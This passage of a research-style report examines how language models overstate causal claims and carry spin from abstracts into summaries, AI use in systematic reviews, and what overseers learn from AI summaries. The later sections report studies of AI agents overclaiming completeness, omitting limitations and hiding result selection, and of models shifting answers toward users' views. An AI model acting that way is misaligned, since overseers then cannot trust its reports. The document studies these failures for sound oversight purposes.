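The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher for the favourable version. Among clinicians and cancer researchers who had answered the same question in the earlier study, ratings were only 0.71 points higher for that version. Models that were good at detecting spin were still susceptible to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts when asked whether they contained spin, but the difference between its benefit ratings for the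 two versions was larger than the experts'.

Some difference between the ratings is reasonable, because the two versions don't contain exactly the same facts. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract adds death rates and another outcome on which the treatments did not differ significantly. Its conclusion can also be criticised, since a trial whose results are compatible with a 26% reduction hasn't shown that the treatment is no better. These points may explain part of the 3.38-point gap, but they don't explain why the experts' ratings changed so much less.

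Yun and colleagues then asked all 22 models to rewrite each abstract for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatments again after reading only these summaries. They still gave higher ratings when the summary was based on the favourable version of an abstract, by 2.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 for GPT-4o mini and 4.3 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which wrote the summary.

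The raters never saw the original abstracts, so the favourable impression must have come from the summaries. No human readers rated the summaries, so how strongly that impression would affect people is unknown. Yun and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models added spin. A summary that repeats "at least as effective" makes a claim as strong as the abstract's. The mistake was in the abstract, and a model could correct it only by comparing the conclusion with the numbers.

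When Yun and colleagues told a model whether the abstract contained spin, the average gap in benefit ratings between the favourable and neutral versions fell from 3.38 to 1.94. It was 1.14 when the model had to check for spin itself and then rate the treatment in the same answer. For one abstract about cervical screening, GPT-4o mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the favourable version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one.

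These prompts changed ratings, but Yun and colleagues did not test whether they would also improve the plain-language summaries. The results were less encouraging on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The average gap started smaller, at 1.99. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it almost unchanged, at 2.00, probably because the models detected spin less accurately in this set.

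All of these studies were randomised trials, so the experiment does not measure how often models present correlations as causes. It examines the related problem of models relying only on the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in at least some fields, a model usually read a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. That study covered one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

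Abstracts also affect how developers evaluate summarisers. *Less is More* (2026) points out that datasets for scientific summarisation commonly treat the author's abstract as the ideal summary. But some abstracts draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence. If an abstract says "prevents" where the results support only "is associated with", a model that writes "prevents" will match the abstract better.

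### Tests of newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the headline test or Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison on 2026 models. The closest work is Belem and colleagues' measurements of certainty. The next table shows what happened when models rewrote single scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*.

| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain |
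|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer changes than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 made slightly more than its small version. GPT-5.4's changes reduced certainty twice as often as they increased it, so a warning that models overstate findings would be wrong for GPT-5.4 on this task. By late 2026, none of these models was its developer's best.

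Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are a reason not to extend that advice to every Claude model or every kind of rewriting.

News style explains part of the problem. Belem and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Gemini model adopted phrases typical of science journalism, with stronger verbs such as "discovered" and fewer hedges. But the models also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of findings when asked only to paraphrase them. Human-written news about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though the journalists worked from more than one sentence and had other aims.

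Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen a claim because it agrees with what they learned in training. They found no meaningful correlation between how far a model supported a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty. The headline experiments also suggest that a model can write a causal sentence without prior support for the link, since nothing in its training would have connected Will Smith films with Kosovo's electricity.

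Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports the first time it paraphrased them. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, 40% were more certain than the original. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models summarise 500 academic abstracts, as a researcher might for a literature review. Among the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the summary, 15% to 25% changed in certainty, fewer than in the single-sentence tests. But the changes were more one-sided, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less well supported than those for single sentences because the team hasn't checked this version of its measure against human ratings.

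The measure also does not count claims that the summary omits. If a summary repeats that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes but omits the next sentence, a caveat that exercise might explain the difference, the repeated claim still counts as unchanged.

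## What the evidence implies for AI-assisted literature review

A systematic review collects the studies on a question using a repeatable method, then combines their findings. Reviewers can now use a language model at every step. The table shows where each of the three tasks arises in a review of coffee and stroke.

| Step | What reviewers do | Task involved | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
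| Search | Look for every relevant paper | Reading the wording | A search for "effect of coffee" misses papers that report only an "association" |
| Screening | Decide which papers qualify, first from abstracts and then from full texts | Judging the warrant, in part | A survey written up in causal language passes as a trial |
| Data extraction | Copy each study's design, numbers and findings into a form | Reading the wording, keeping the strength | "Was associated with fewer strokes" becomes "reduced strokes" |
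| Appraisal | Rate how far flaws could have distorted each result | Judging the warrant | Nobody notices that the researchers didn't record exercise |
| Synthesis | Combine the results, rate the certainty of the whole and write the conclusions | Judging the warrant, keeping the strength | Thirty surveys become "research shows that coffee prevents strokes" |

An early mistake can affect every later step. Reviewers appraise trials and observational studies with different tools, so if a model records a survey as a trial, the next person or program will check the randomisation instead of looking for confounders.

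### Screening papers and identifying their design

Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016. According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, AI-assisted screening generally keeps 88% to 96% of eligible studies, but it rejects anywhere from 44% to 81% of ineligible ones. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite an estimated 13% risk that a single person screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study. These figures cover every criterion for inclusion, such as age group and treatment, so they don't show how often a model misidentifies a study's design.

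*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could fill in 48 fields for each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Both models identified the study design correctly in all eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that misidentified 30% of designs would still get all eight right about one time in 17.

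A case study in health economics, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, had a much worse result. Study characteristics were the least accurate data type, at 63%, compared with 84% for healthcare resource use. The two results may differ partly because Vivekanantha and colleagues counted easy items, such as the journal's name, as study characteristics. Studies of extraction have also concentrated on randomised trials, but causal exaggeration is mainly a risk with other designs. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* calls the potential of models for those designs unclear.

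### Extracting data

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared data extraction by people alone with extraction by a Claude model whose output a person then checked. The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies in six ongoing reviews.

| | Model plus human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
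| Share of reported data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The model also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But nobody tested it without a human check, so the result doesn't show how many mistakes the checkers corrected.

Vivekanantha and colleagues tested models alone. GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 328 of 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 326, about 85% each. They report in the abstract that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their results add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%.

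Most of those errors were omissions of minor details, and missing data was also the most common error in both workflows that Gartlehner and colleagues compared. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise found that models were precise but left out key information, although customised prompts improved recall by up to 15%. Omissions can be especially harmful when a finding is observational. If the form for a coffee study leaves out which factors the researchers adjusted for, readers who rely on it can't judge whether exercise, rather than coffee, explains the result.

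These accuracy figures all combine many kinds of data, such as patient numbers, ages and outcomes. A model could copy every number correctly but write "reduced" where the paper had "was associated with", and its score would hardly change.

### Rating the risk of bias

Reviewers rate each study's risk of bias with a standard tool. RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, covers five sources of bias: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers rate each source, and the trial overall, as low risk, some concerns or high risk. RoB 1 is the older version, and ROBINS-I is the equivalent for non-randomised studies.

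*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 200 published trials with those in existing reviews. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 trials and added a panel of three people who hadn't seen the published ratings. The table gives the kappa for each comparison. Gandhi and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

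| Study | Who was compared | Tool | Trials | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models and published ratings | RoB 1 | 100 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models and published ratings | RoB 2 | 100 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 and published ratings | RoB 2 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 and the new panel | RoB 2 | 50 | 0.23 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Published ratings and the new panel | RoB 2 | 50 | 0.36 |
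| Gandhi and colleagues | Members of the new panel | RoB 2 | 50 | 0.56 |

The models' agreement with published RoB 2 ratings was barely better than chance, but people don't agree well either. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa between trained reviewers at 0.15 to 0.20. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the consensus ratings of three experienced reviewers on 46 trials differed significantly from Cochrane's published judgements. A model's low kappa with one set of human ratings therefore partly reflects how unreliable those ratings are. The models were also inconsistent across sessions. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated the RoB 2 assessments, the kappa between a model's first and second ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52.

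Most of the models were stricter than people. In the 50-trial test, o3 rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the original reviewers. The panel agreed with only 5 of those 17 ratings, though it had at least some concerns about 10 of the other 12. Gemini Flash 2.0 was an exception in the larger study, where it identified just 5% of the high-risk trials.

Models can be too lenient as well as too strict, so a reviewer can't correct for models' errors by assuming they are always too strict. Models gave higher scores than people did on AGREE II, a tool for rating the quality of clinical guidelines, in both of the comparisons covered by *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*. They also sometimes credited guidelines with details that were missing.

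Nyrhi and colleagues suspected that the models were strict because they couldn't retrieve the trials' protocols, which a rater needs in order to spot selective reporting. But when the researchers replaced the models' ratings of selective reporting with the human ones wherever a protocol was missing, overall agreement hardly changed.

These tests used models from early 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. The evidence has a bigger gap for observational studies, where the only ROBINS-I result that Gandhi and colleagues cite is 61% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters. Rating a trial with RoB 2 requires little attention to confounders, but they are the main issue for the coffee study.

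Agreement is higher on what a paper reports. STROBE is a checklist of what authors should report about an observational study. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), the three groups agreed on 85% of STROBE ratings, though the study covered only 17 rheumatology articles. A good STROBE score doesn't mean a study supports a causal claim. The coffee researchers could satisfy the checklist by stating clearly which factors they recorded, even if exercise wasn't one of them.

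### Rating the certainty of the evidence

After appraising individual studies, reviewers rate the evidence as a whole. GRADE, a widely used system for this, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. There is little evidence on how well language models assign these levels.

In the closest test, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on their internal states did better, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But it relied largely on vocabulary, and what it learned did not transfer to other topics or grading systems.

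The test was close to impossible for the models. They were given only the claim, without the studies behind it. Also, 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims came from a database of trials, and their grades were bands of an automatically generated risk-of-bias score. An expert given only the sentence "Treatment A reduced pain" couldn't work out that grade either. The result shows that asking such a model to judge the strength of evidence from a bare sentence is pointless, but it doesn't show how well a model would apply GRADE to the full studies.

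### When a tool sees only the abstract

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a review tool may have access only to the abstract. Mike Thelwall examined the risk in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, the full text of articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. It produced complete ratings for 14,149 articles.

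In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. A tool that reads only abstracts may therefore find stronger claims than the authors make in the discussion.

All eight journals belong to one publisher, MDPI, and no person checked the model's ratings. Thelwall argues that human ratings were unnecessary because the question was how a model would read the text. That is reasonable for predicting what a tool might pass on, but it leaves open whether human readers would see the same difference. The model also had the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the study doesn't directly test a tool that has only the abstract. The ratings concern how firmly authors state a result, not whether they present it as causal.

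The writing in papers may also be getting more confident. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences and found 23% less hedging in those submitted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They present this as evidence that writing with language models "produces more confident" prose.

That is a causal claim based on a before-and-after comparison, and there are other possible explanations. Thelwall cites an earlier study that found hedging in the journal *Science* declining between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. About a third of the later papers also came from two conferences with no earlier papers in the collection, and the later papers were 48% longer on average. Language models may well have contributed, but this comparison can't show how much.

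### How errors add up

Suppose a review covers 30 observational findings, and a model has a 10% chance of restating each one as causal. The expected number of exaggerated findings is 30 × 0.10 = 3. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The 10% rate is an assumption, but even a much lower rate would still be a problem. For there to be a 95% chance that none of 30 findings is exaggerated, the model could exaggerate no more than about one finding in 600.

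Errors may not be independent, because the model uses the same prompt each time and may misread the same phrase in several papers. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the prompt makes the model exaggerate all 30 findings and a 90% chance that it exaggerates none. The expected number of exaggerated findings is still 3, but the chance of at least one is only 10%.

Consistent exaggeration and scattered errors need different checks. If the model exaggerates everything, a reviewer who compares a single finding with its source will notice. If three of 30 findings contain errors, a spot check of five will miss all three about 57% of the time.

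The three errors could also influence the conclusions disproportionately. Suppose the notes use "associated with" for 27 coffee studies and "reduces" for the other three. All 30 have the same design, but the person or model writing the synthesis may mistake those three for the strongest studies and base the conclusion on them.

### What Cochrane and similar bodies require

Flemyng and colleagues set out a joint position on AI for four organisations that publish evidence reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, and a human must oversee the AI's work.

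Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions about which studies qualify, data extraction, risk-of-bias assessments, GRADE ratings, and text that summarises the strength of the evidence. The same applies to plain-language summaries, where a request for simpler wording can strengthen a causal claim. Authors have to name the tool, its version and the date, explain what they used it for, justify the choice with evidence of how well it performs, and describe its limitations. They generally don't have to declare help with spelling or grammar, even though a model asked only to tidy a sentence might change "had a reduced risk" to "reduced the risk".

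The position rests on RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence reviews. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, explains that the current recommendation for every tool based on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations". Authors must either have people verify the output or test the tool within their own review. Where RAISE requires human verification, this typically means reading the entire output and correcting it where necessary.

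No agreed standard exists for how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane has set thresholds for its trial of AI tools, which covers about 15 review updates. It will stop using a tool for data extraction if the tool finds less than 92% of the data or makes major errors in more than 3%. If the definitions match, both workflows in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues would have missed the 92% threshold, including the one with only people.

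The trial covers only screening and data extraction, which Cochrane considers the most promising uses. It will therefore provide little evidence of how well models judge whether a study supports a causal claim. The joint statement doesn't set a separate rule for causal wording, so a review team that wants one has to write its own.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

No study seems to have tested whether any of the four safeguards below reduces causal exaggeration in AI-assisted reviews, so the case for each depends on related evidence.

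| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the design beside each claim | A causal statement based on a survey | A wrongly recorded design |
| Quoting the source sentence | A summary that is stronger than its source | Overclaiming in the source itself |
| A separate checking pass by a model | Mistakes in the first model's output | Mistakes that both models make |
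| Human review of causal statements | Causal claims that the study doesn't support | Causal findings that the model has weakened |

The University of Pennsylvania experiments support recording each study's design, because clear design labels and associational language weakened the effect of causal phrasing on readers. A recorded design also lets software pick out every causal statement that comes from an observational study. Some of these statements will be legitimate, such as those from good natural experiments, so the software should send them all to a person rather than rewrite them automatically.

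*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) includes quoting the source in a test of risk-of-bias ratings. The rater is instructed to select the sentences that bear on a question, match them to the criteria for each rating, and only then decide. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the paper, and a person can then compare "was associated with" and "reduced" in seconds. The quotation should come from the results or discussion where possible, since the abstract may already overclaim, and it should include any caveat in the next sentence.

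The evidence for a separate checking pass is mixed. The protocol for a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), states that nobody yet knows whether a model can reliably find and correct its own extraction errors. Checking with a different model may help, but only to a limited extent. In the study by Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did not give a fully correct answer in 56 fields, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 11 of them. The two models gave the same answer in 342 fields, but 27 of those shared answers were incomplete, so agreement between models is a poor reason to skip a human check.

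For causal claims, the second model can receive only the quoted sentence and the summary, rather than check the whole extraction, and decide whether the summary makes a stronger or weaker claim. This is safer than telling the model to be cautious, which can also weaken sound causal findings.

Human review has the most direct support, because people checking a model's extractions were at least as accurate as people working alone. But 9% of the data was still wrong after they checked it, and the study didn't measure claim strength. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a systematic review of evaluations, concludes that the evidence doesn't support using these models without human involvement. Across those evaluations, the models got a median of 27% of risk-of-bias assessments wrong.

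Reviewers can save time by reading only the statements that a program labels causal, but the program will miss some. Suppose it recognises 86% of causal sentences, as BioBERT did with direct causal claims, and the reviewer corrects every exaggeration it flags. In the example with 30 findings, the expected number of exaggerations falls from 3 to about 0.4, and the chance of at least one falls from 96% to about 34%. For a review this size, it is better for a person to compare all 30 findings with their quoted sources, which also catches cases where a model has turned a trial's causal result into an association.

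## What a human overseer learns from an AI summary of evidence

A manager, official or safety board that has to approve a plan may see only an AI summary of the evidence, while someone writing a literature review can open the paper behind any statement. What these overseers learn depends on how they interpret causal wording and on what the summary leaves out.

### How readers respond to causal wording

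Adams and colleagues asked people to rate or rank news headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Readers judged "makes" and "increases" the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". They judged phrases such as "might cause" and "associated with" the least causal, and didn't reliably tell them apart.

Moving a claim to another level on the four-level scale therefore doesn't always change what readers believe. Changing "is associated with" to "might reduce" may make little difference to them, but changing "might reduce" to "reduces" moves the claim from the least causal group to the most causal. Wright and Augenstein's 2021 models detected this second kind of change least reliably.

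Wording can influence even trained readers. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues recruited 142 people, mostly psychology faculty, postdocs and doctoral students, and showed each of them abstracts of two invented observational studies. One study connected young children's scientific reasoning with going to college, and the other connected third-grade reading with a later test score. Each abstract had a causal version, in which a higher early score "causes" the later outcome, and another version in which it "predicts" the outcome. Both versions described the same design and analysis and ended by recommending better early teaching.

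Readers gave the studies an average of 2.80 out of 5 for quality when the abstract said "causes" and 3.24 when it said "predicts". They also rated the recommendation as slightly better supported with "predicts" (2.24 against 2.07). This difference in support was significant in the full sample but not in any of the three smaller samples that the researchers also analysed. Both support ratings are close to 2, which meant "weakly", so readers were sceptical of the recommendation with either verb.

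Afterwards, the researchers asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language. Only 63 people correctly answered one, and 53 said both. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suspect that many of the 53 read "predict" as causal. A summariser that replaces "causes" with "predicts" but keeps the recommendation could therefore make a weak study look better without making its advice less persuasive.

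In *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024) tested 661 introductory statistics students at the start of term and 473 at the end. Each student read four invented findings, such as one about vaping and anxiety, and rated from 0 to 100 their confidence that one thing had made the other happen. The researchers randomly assigned one of six wordings, from "caused" to a plain comparison followed by a rival explanation, such as that anxious students are more likely to take up vaping.

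The largest effect of wording was about 7 points. At the start of term, students were hardly more likely to believe a causal claim when it said "caused" than when it said "was associated with", but the rival explanations lowered their belief. Belief varied more between topics than between wordings. For example, students were readier to believe that vaping affects anxiety than that yoga affects falls among older people. Hill and colleagues suggest that students relied on what they already believed about the topic. The students all came from one university. They weren't told how the studies were done, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used that information.

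Correlational wording alone often doesn't stop readers from inferring causation. According to the news site Silicon Canals, about half of the readers in the University of Pennsylvania experiment summarized an abstract in causal terms even though it contained only associational language.

### Approving a change because of one word

Suppose an AI company trains a new version of a chatbot with extra examples of refusing dangerous requests, and also removes dangerous material from the training data. The old version gave unsafe answers to 60 of 1,000 test requests, and the new one gave them to 30. The company's safety board reads in an AI summary that "refusal training reduced unsafe answers by half". The board has to decide whether to use refusal training on a second chatbot, whose data nobody has cleaned.

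The table shows how many unsafe answers per 1,000 requests we would expect under three explanations.

| What produced the fall | Neither change | Refusal training only | Data clean-up only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Data clean-up | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Both, equally | 60 | 45 | 45 | 30 |

The company tested only versions with neither change or with both, and all three explanations predict the same results for those. If the clean-up caused the entire drop, the second chatbot will still give 60 unsafe answers, not the 30 the board expects. One more run, with refusal training alone, would distinguish between the explanations. The board has no reason to ask for it, because "reduced" suggests that the cause is already known.

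The board also can't tell whether the team or the summariser made the mistake, because the sentence in the summary is the same either way. If the team wrote in its report that refusal training reduced unsafe answers, the summariser copied an overclaim, and the remedy is another run. If the team wrote only that the run with both changes had fewer unsafe answers, the summariser introduced the exaggeration, and correcting the summary would be enough.

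If the team's report doesn't mention the clean-up, only the records of the run will show it. This matters more as AI agents do research and write the reports themselves. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to review sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete reviews either claimed that the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers eight models with 100 research tasks each, found overclaiming in 625 of 800 cases and omitted limitations in 498. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) discusses agents that trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

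These figures cover every kind of overclaiming, so they don't measure how often agents mistake a correlation for an effect. However, they show that an accurate summary of an agent's report can still mislead readers about what the agent did.

No study seems to have tested whether overseers approve interventions because a summary presented a correlation as a cause. The claim that they would is an inference from the reader experiments and from evidence that AI summaries affect opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, each kind moved attitudes towards its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries stressing harms also changed support for related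 policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while those stressing benefits had no clear effect on it.

The people in that experiment weren't responsible for a decision, and the summaries differed in which side they took rather than in causal wording. A safety board may read more carefully, but it may also have less time per document and no search results below the summary to compare it with.

### The same gap in research on AI systems

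Some of the evidence people use to assess AI systems comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares what the methods in interpretability papers can establish with what the papers claim. It places both on a ladder with the same three levels as CLadder's questions.

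| Rung | A method that reaches it | Wording that asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's internal numbers | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Changing or removing part of the computation and observing the output | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | Showing that the behaviour depends on this part and that no other would do | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

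In one of their examples, a probe uses a pattern in a model's internal numbers to predict whether the model will refuse a request. The pattern correlates with refusal, but an earlier step in the computation may cause both, so strengthening the pattern might have no effect on refusals. If the researchers write that the model "encodes" refusal at this point in the computation, an overseer may conclude that the researchers have found a way to control it.

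The analysis covered 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 with a usable score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 41.1% and two rungs for 12.4%, as when researchers used only a probe but wrote "encodes". Such gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere (53.3% against 52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain them.

The 53.5% figure is less reliable than it looks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original labels with some human oversight. When seven models labelled the same claims under a fixed procedure, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The researchers had set a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the wording's rung, just below the threshold. The models were also trained on much the same literature,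 so they could agree and all be wrong.

Agreement on confidence ratings was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.11. The original labels had lower confidence ratings where the gap was larger, possibly because those claims were harder to judge, but Joshi and colleagues warn that the pattern may be specific to one model. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own confidence at 4.99 out of 5 on average. An overseer who sees a confidence rating of "5 out of 5" in an AI summary learns little from it without knowing how that model uses the scale.

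The result also depends heavily on the meaning of a few words. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" informally to mean only "is decodable from". Their coding rules put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but their paper's closing checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. For 12 claims, the gap rested only on conventional wording. When they recounted those claims as having no gap, the rate fell to 47.0%. Their rules also ignore hedges, so "may encode" scores the same as "encodes".

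Joshi and colleagues say that the rate shouldn't be cited as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured the stronger meaning that a policymaker, or anyone else skimming an abstract, could take from it. Specialists may know that "encodes" is shorthand, but an overseer from outside the field probably doesn't, and they can't learn this from a summary that repeats the word without the paper's qualifications.

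### What AI summaries offer an overseer

Without an AI summary, an overseer would often read a human summary, or nothing, rather than read every source carefully. Human summaries exaggerate too, as the studies of press releases found. An organisation can also give a model one set of instructions, test them on known cases and apply them to every document, which is much harder to do with a hundred writers.

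Models can check claims cheaply. The relabelling by Joshi and colleagues took 1,468 calls to eight models and cost about $139, or less than 10 cents per judgement. At that price, a model could compare the wording of every claim with the method behind it, even across more reports than a board would read in full.

Models also respond to instructions. Silicon Canals reports that when the Pennsylvania group asked five models to be cautious, an average of only 5.0% of their summaries contained causal claims. But the source papers were all cross-sectional, so this is weak evidence of how the prompt would affect summaries of sound causal findings.

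Balani and Panda (2026) included sound findings in *Reporting Under Pressure*. They gave a model fixed tables of results with one of four instructions, and ran each combination of table and instruction 30 times. A second model judged whether each conclusion was right. The table shows the share of wrong conclusions.

| What the data show | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to look for support | Told to look for flaws |
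|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The second row is encouraging because no instruction led the model to accept the confounded result. But its data included the results of a check for the confounder and a flag showing that the effect had failed. The summariser in the refusal-training example would have no such flag unless somebody had recorded the clean-up and tested for its influence.

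An overseer who is worried about exaggeration might ask the model to criticize a finding harshly. In this experiment, that instruction led the model to cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look for support in the small study's data, the model usually declined to claim a benefit but called the result a clean null, although the study was too small to rule out an effect. The neutral request produced almost no errors with any of the data.

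AI agents don't always oversell their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies of AI-run research in which agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Agents working under a lead agent misreported results five times. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five errors.

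### Shared errors and agreeable answers

If many officials rely on the same model, they can all adopt the same misreading. They may then take their agreement as confirmation, although it comes from a single source. This is an inference from how people use the tools, and nobody appears to have measured it for causal claims.

Asking a second model helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a test question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, where chance would produce about 13%, and 60% of the time on another. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

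Suppose a model exaggerates ten findings and a second model checks its summaries. If the checker misses one exaggeration in ten, one gets through, but if it shares the first model's misreading in half of the cases, at least five do. Neither of those papers tested causal wording, so it is unknown how often the two models would share a misreading on this task.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. *BASIL* (2025) reports that models shifted their stated beliefs towards a belief attributed to the user, but shifted much less when it was attributed to a third party. The University of Pennsylvania group saw something similar in summaries of research. An overseer who already thinks that refusal training works may reveal this in the request, receive a summary that favours that view, and count it as independent support. The topic effects that Hill and colleagues found suggest that this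 overseer would also be less likely to question a causal claim about refusal training.

These problems are more serious when an overseer uses an AI summary to make a decision than when they use it to choose what to check. If a model wrongly flags a sound claim, the overseer loses a few minutes checking the source, but if it presents a correlation as an effect and nobody checks, the overseer may approve something that doesn't work. On present evidence, it is reasonable to let models search large numbers of reports for claims that need checking, but not to approve an intervention because a summary uses the word "reduced".

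### What the summary should contain

Replacing "reduced" with "was associated with" would make the refusal-training summary more accurate, but the board still wouldn't know about the data clean-up. The items in the next table would give the board something to check.

| Item | In the refusal-training example | What the overseer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The source's own sentence and its location | The sentence in the team's results that gives the two counts | Whether the summariser strengthened the claim |
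| Every known difference between the things compared | Refusal training and data clean-up | Whether something else could explain the result |
| What nobody has tested | Refusal training alone | Which further run would settle the matter |
| The conditions of the test | One chatbot, 1,000 test requests | Whether the result is likely to apply to the second chatbot |
| What the summariser read | The team's report, but not the records of the run | Whether an unreported difference might exist |

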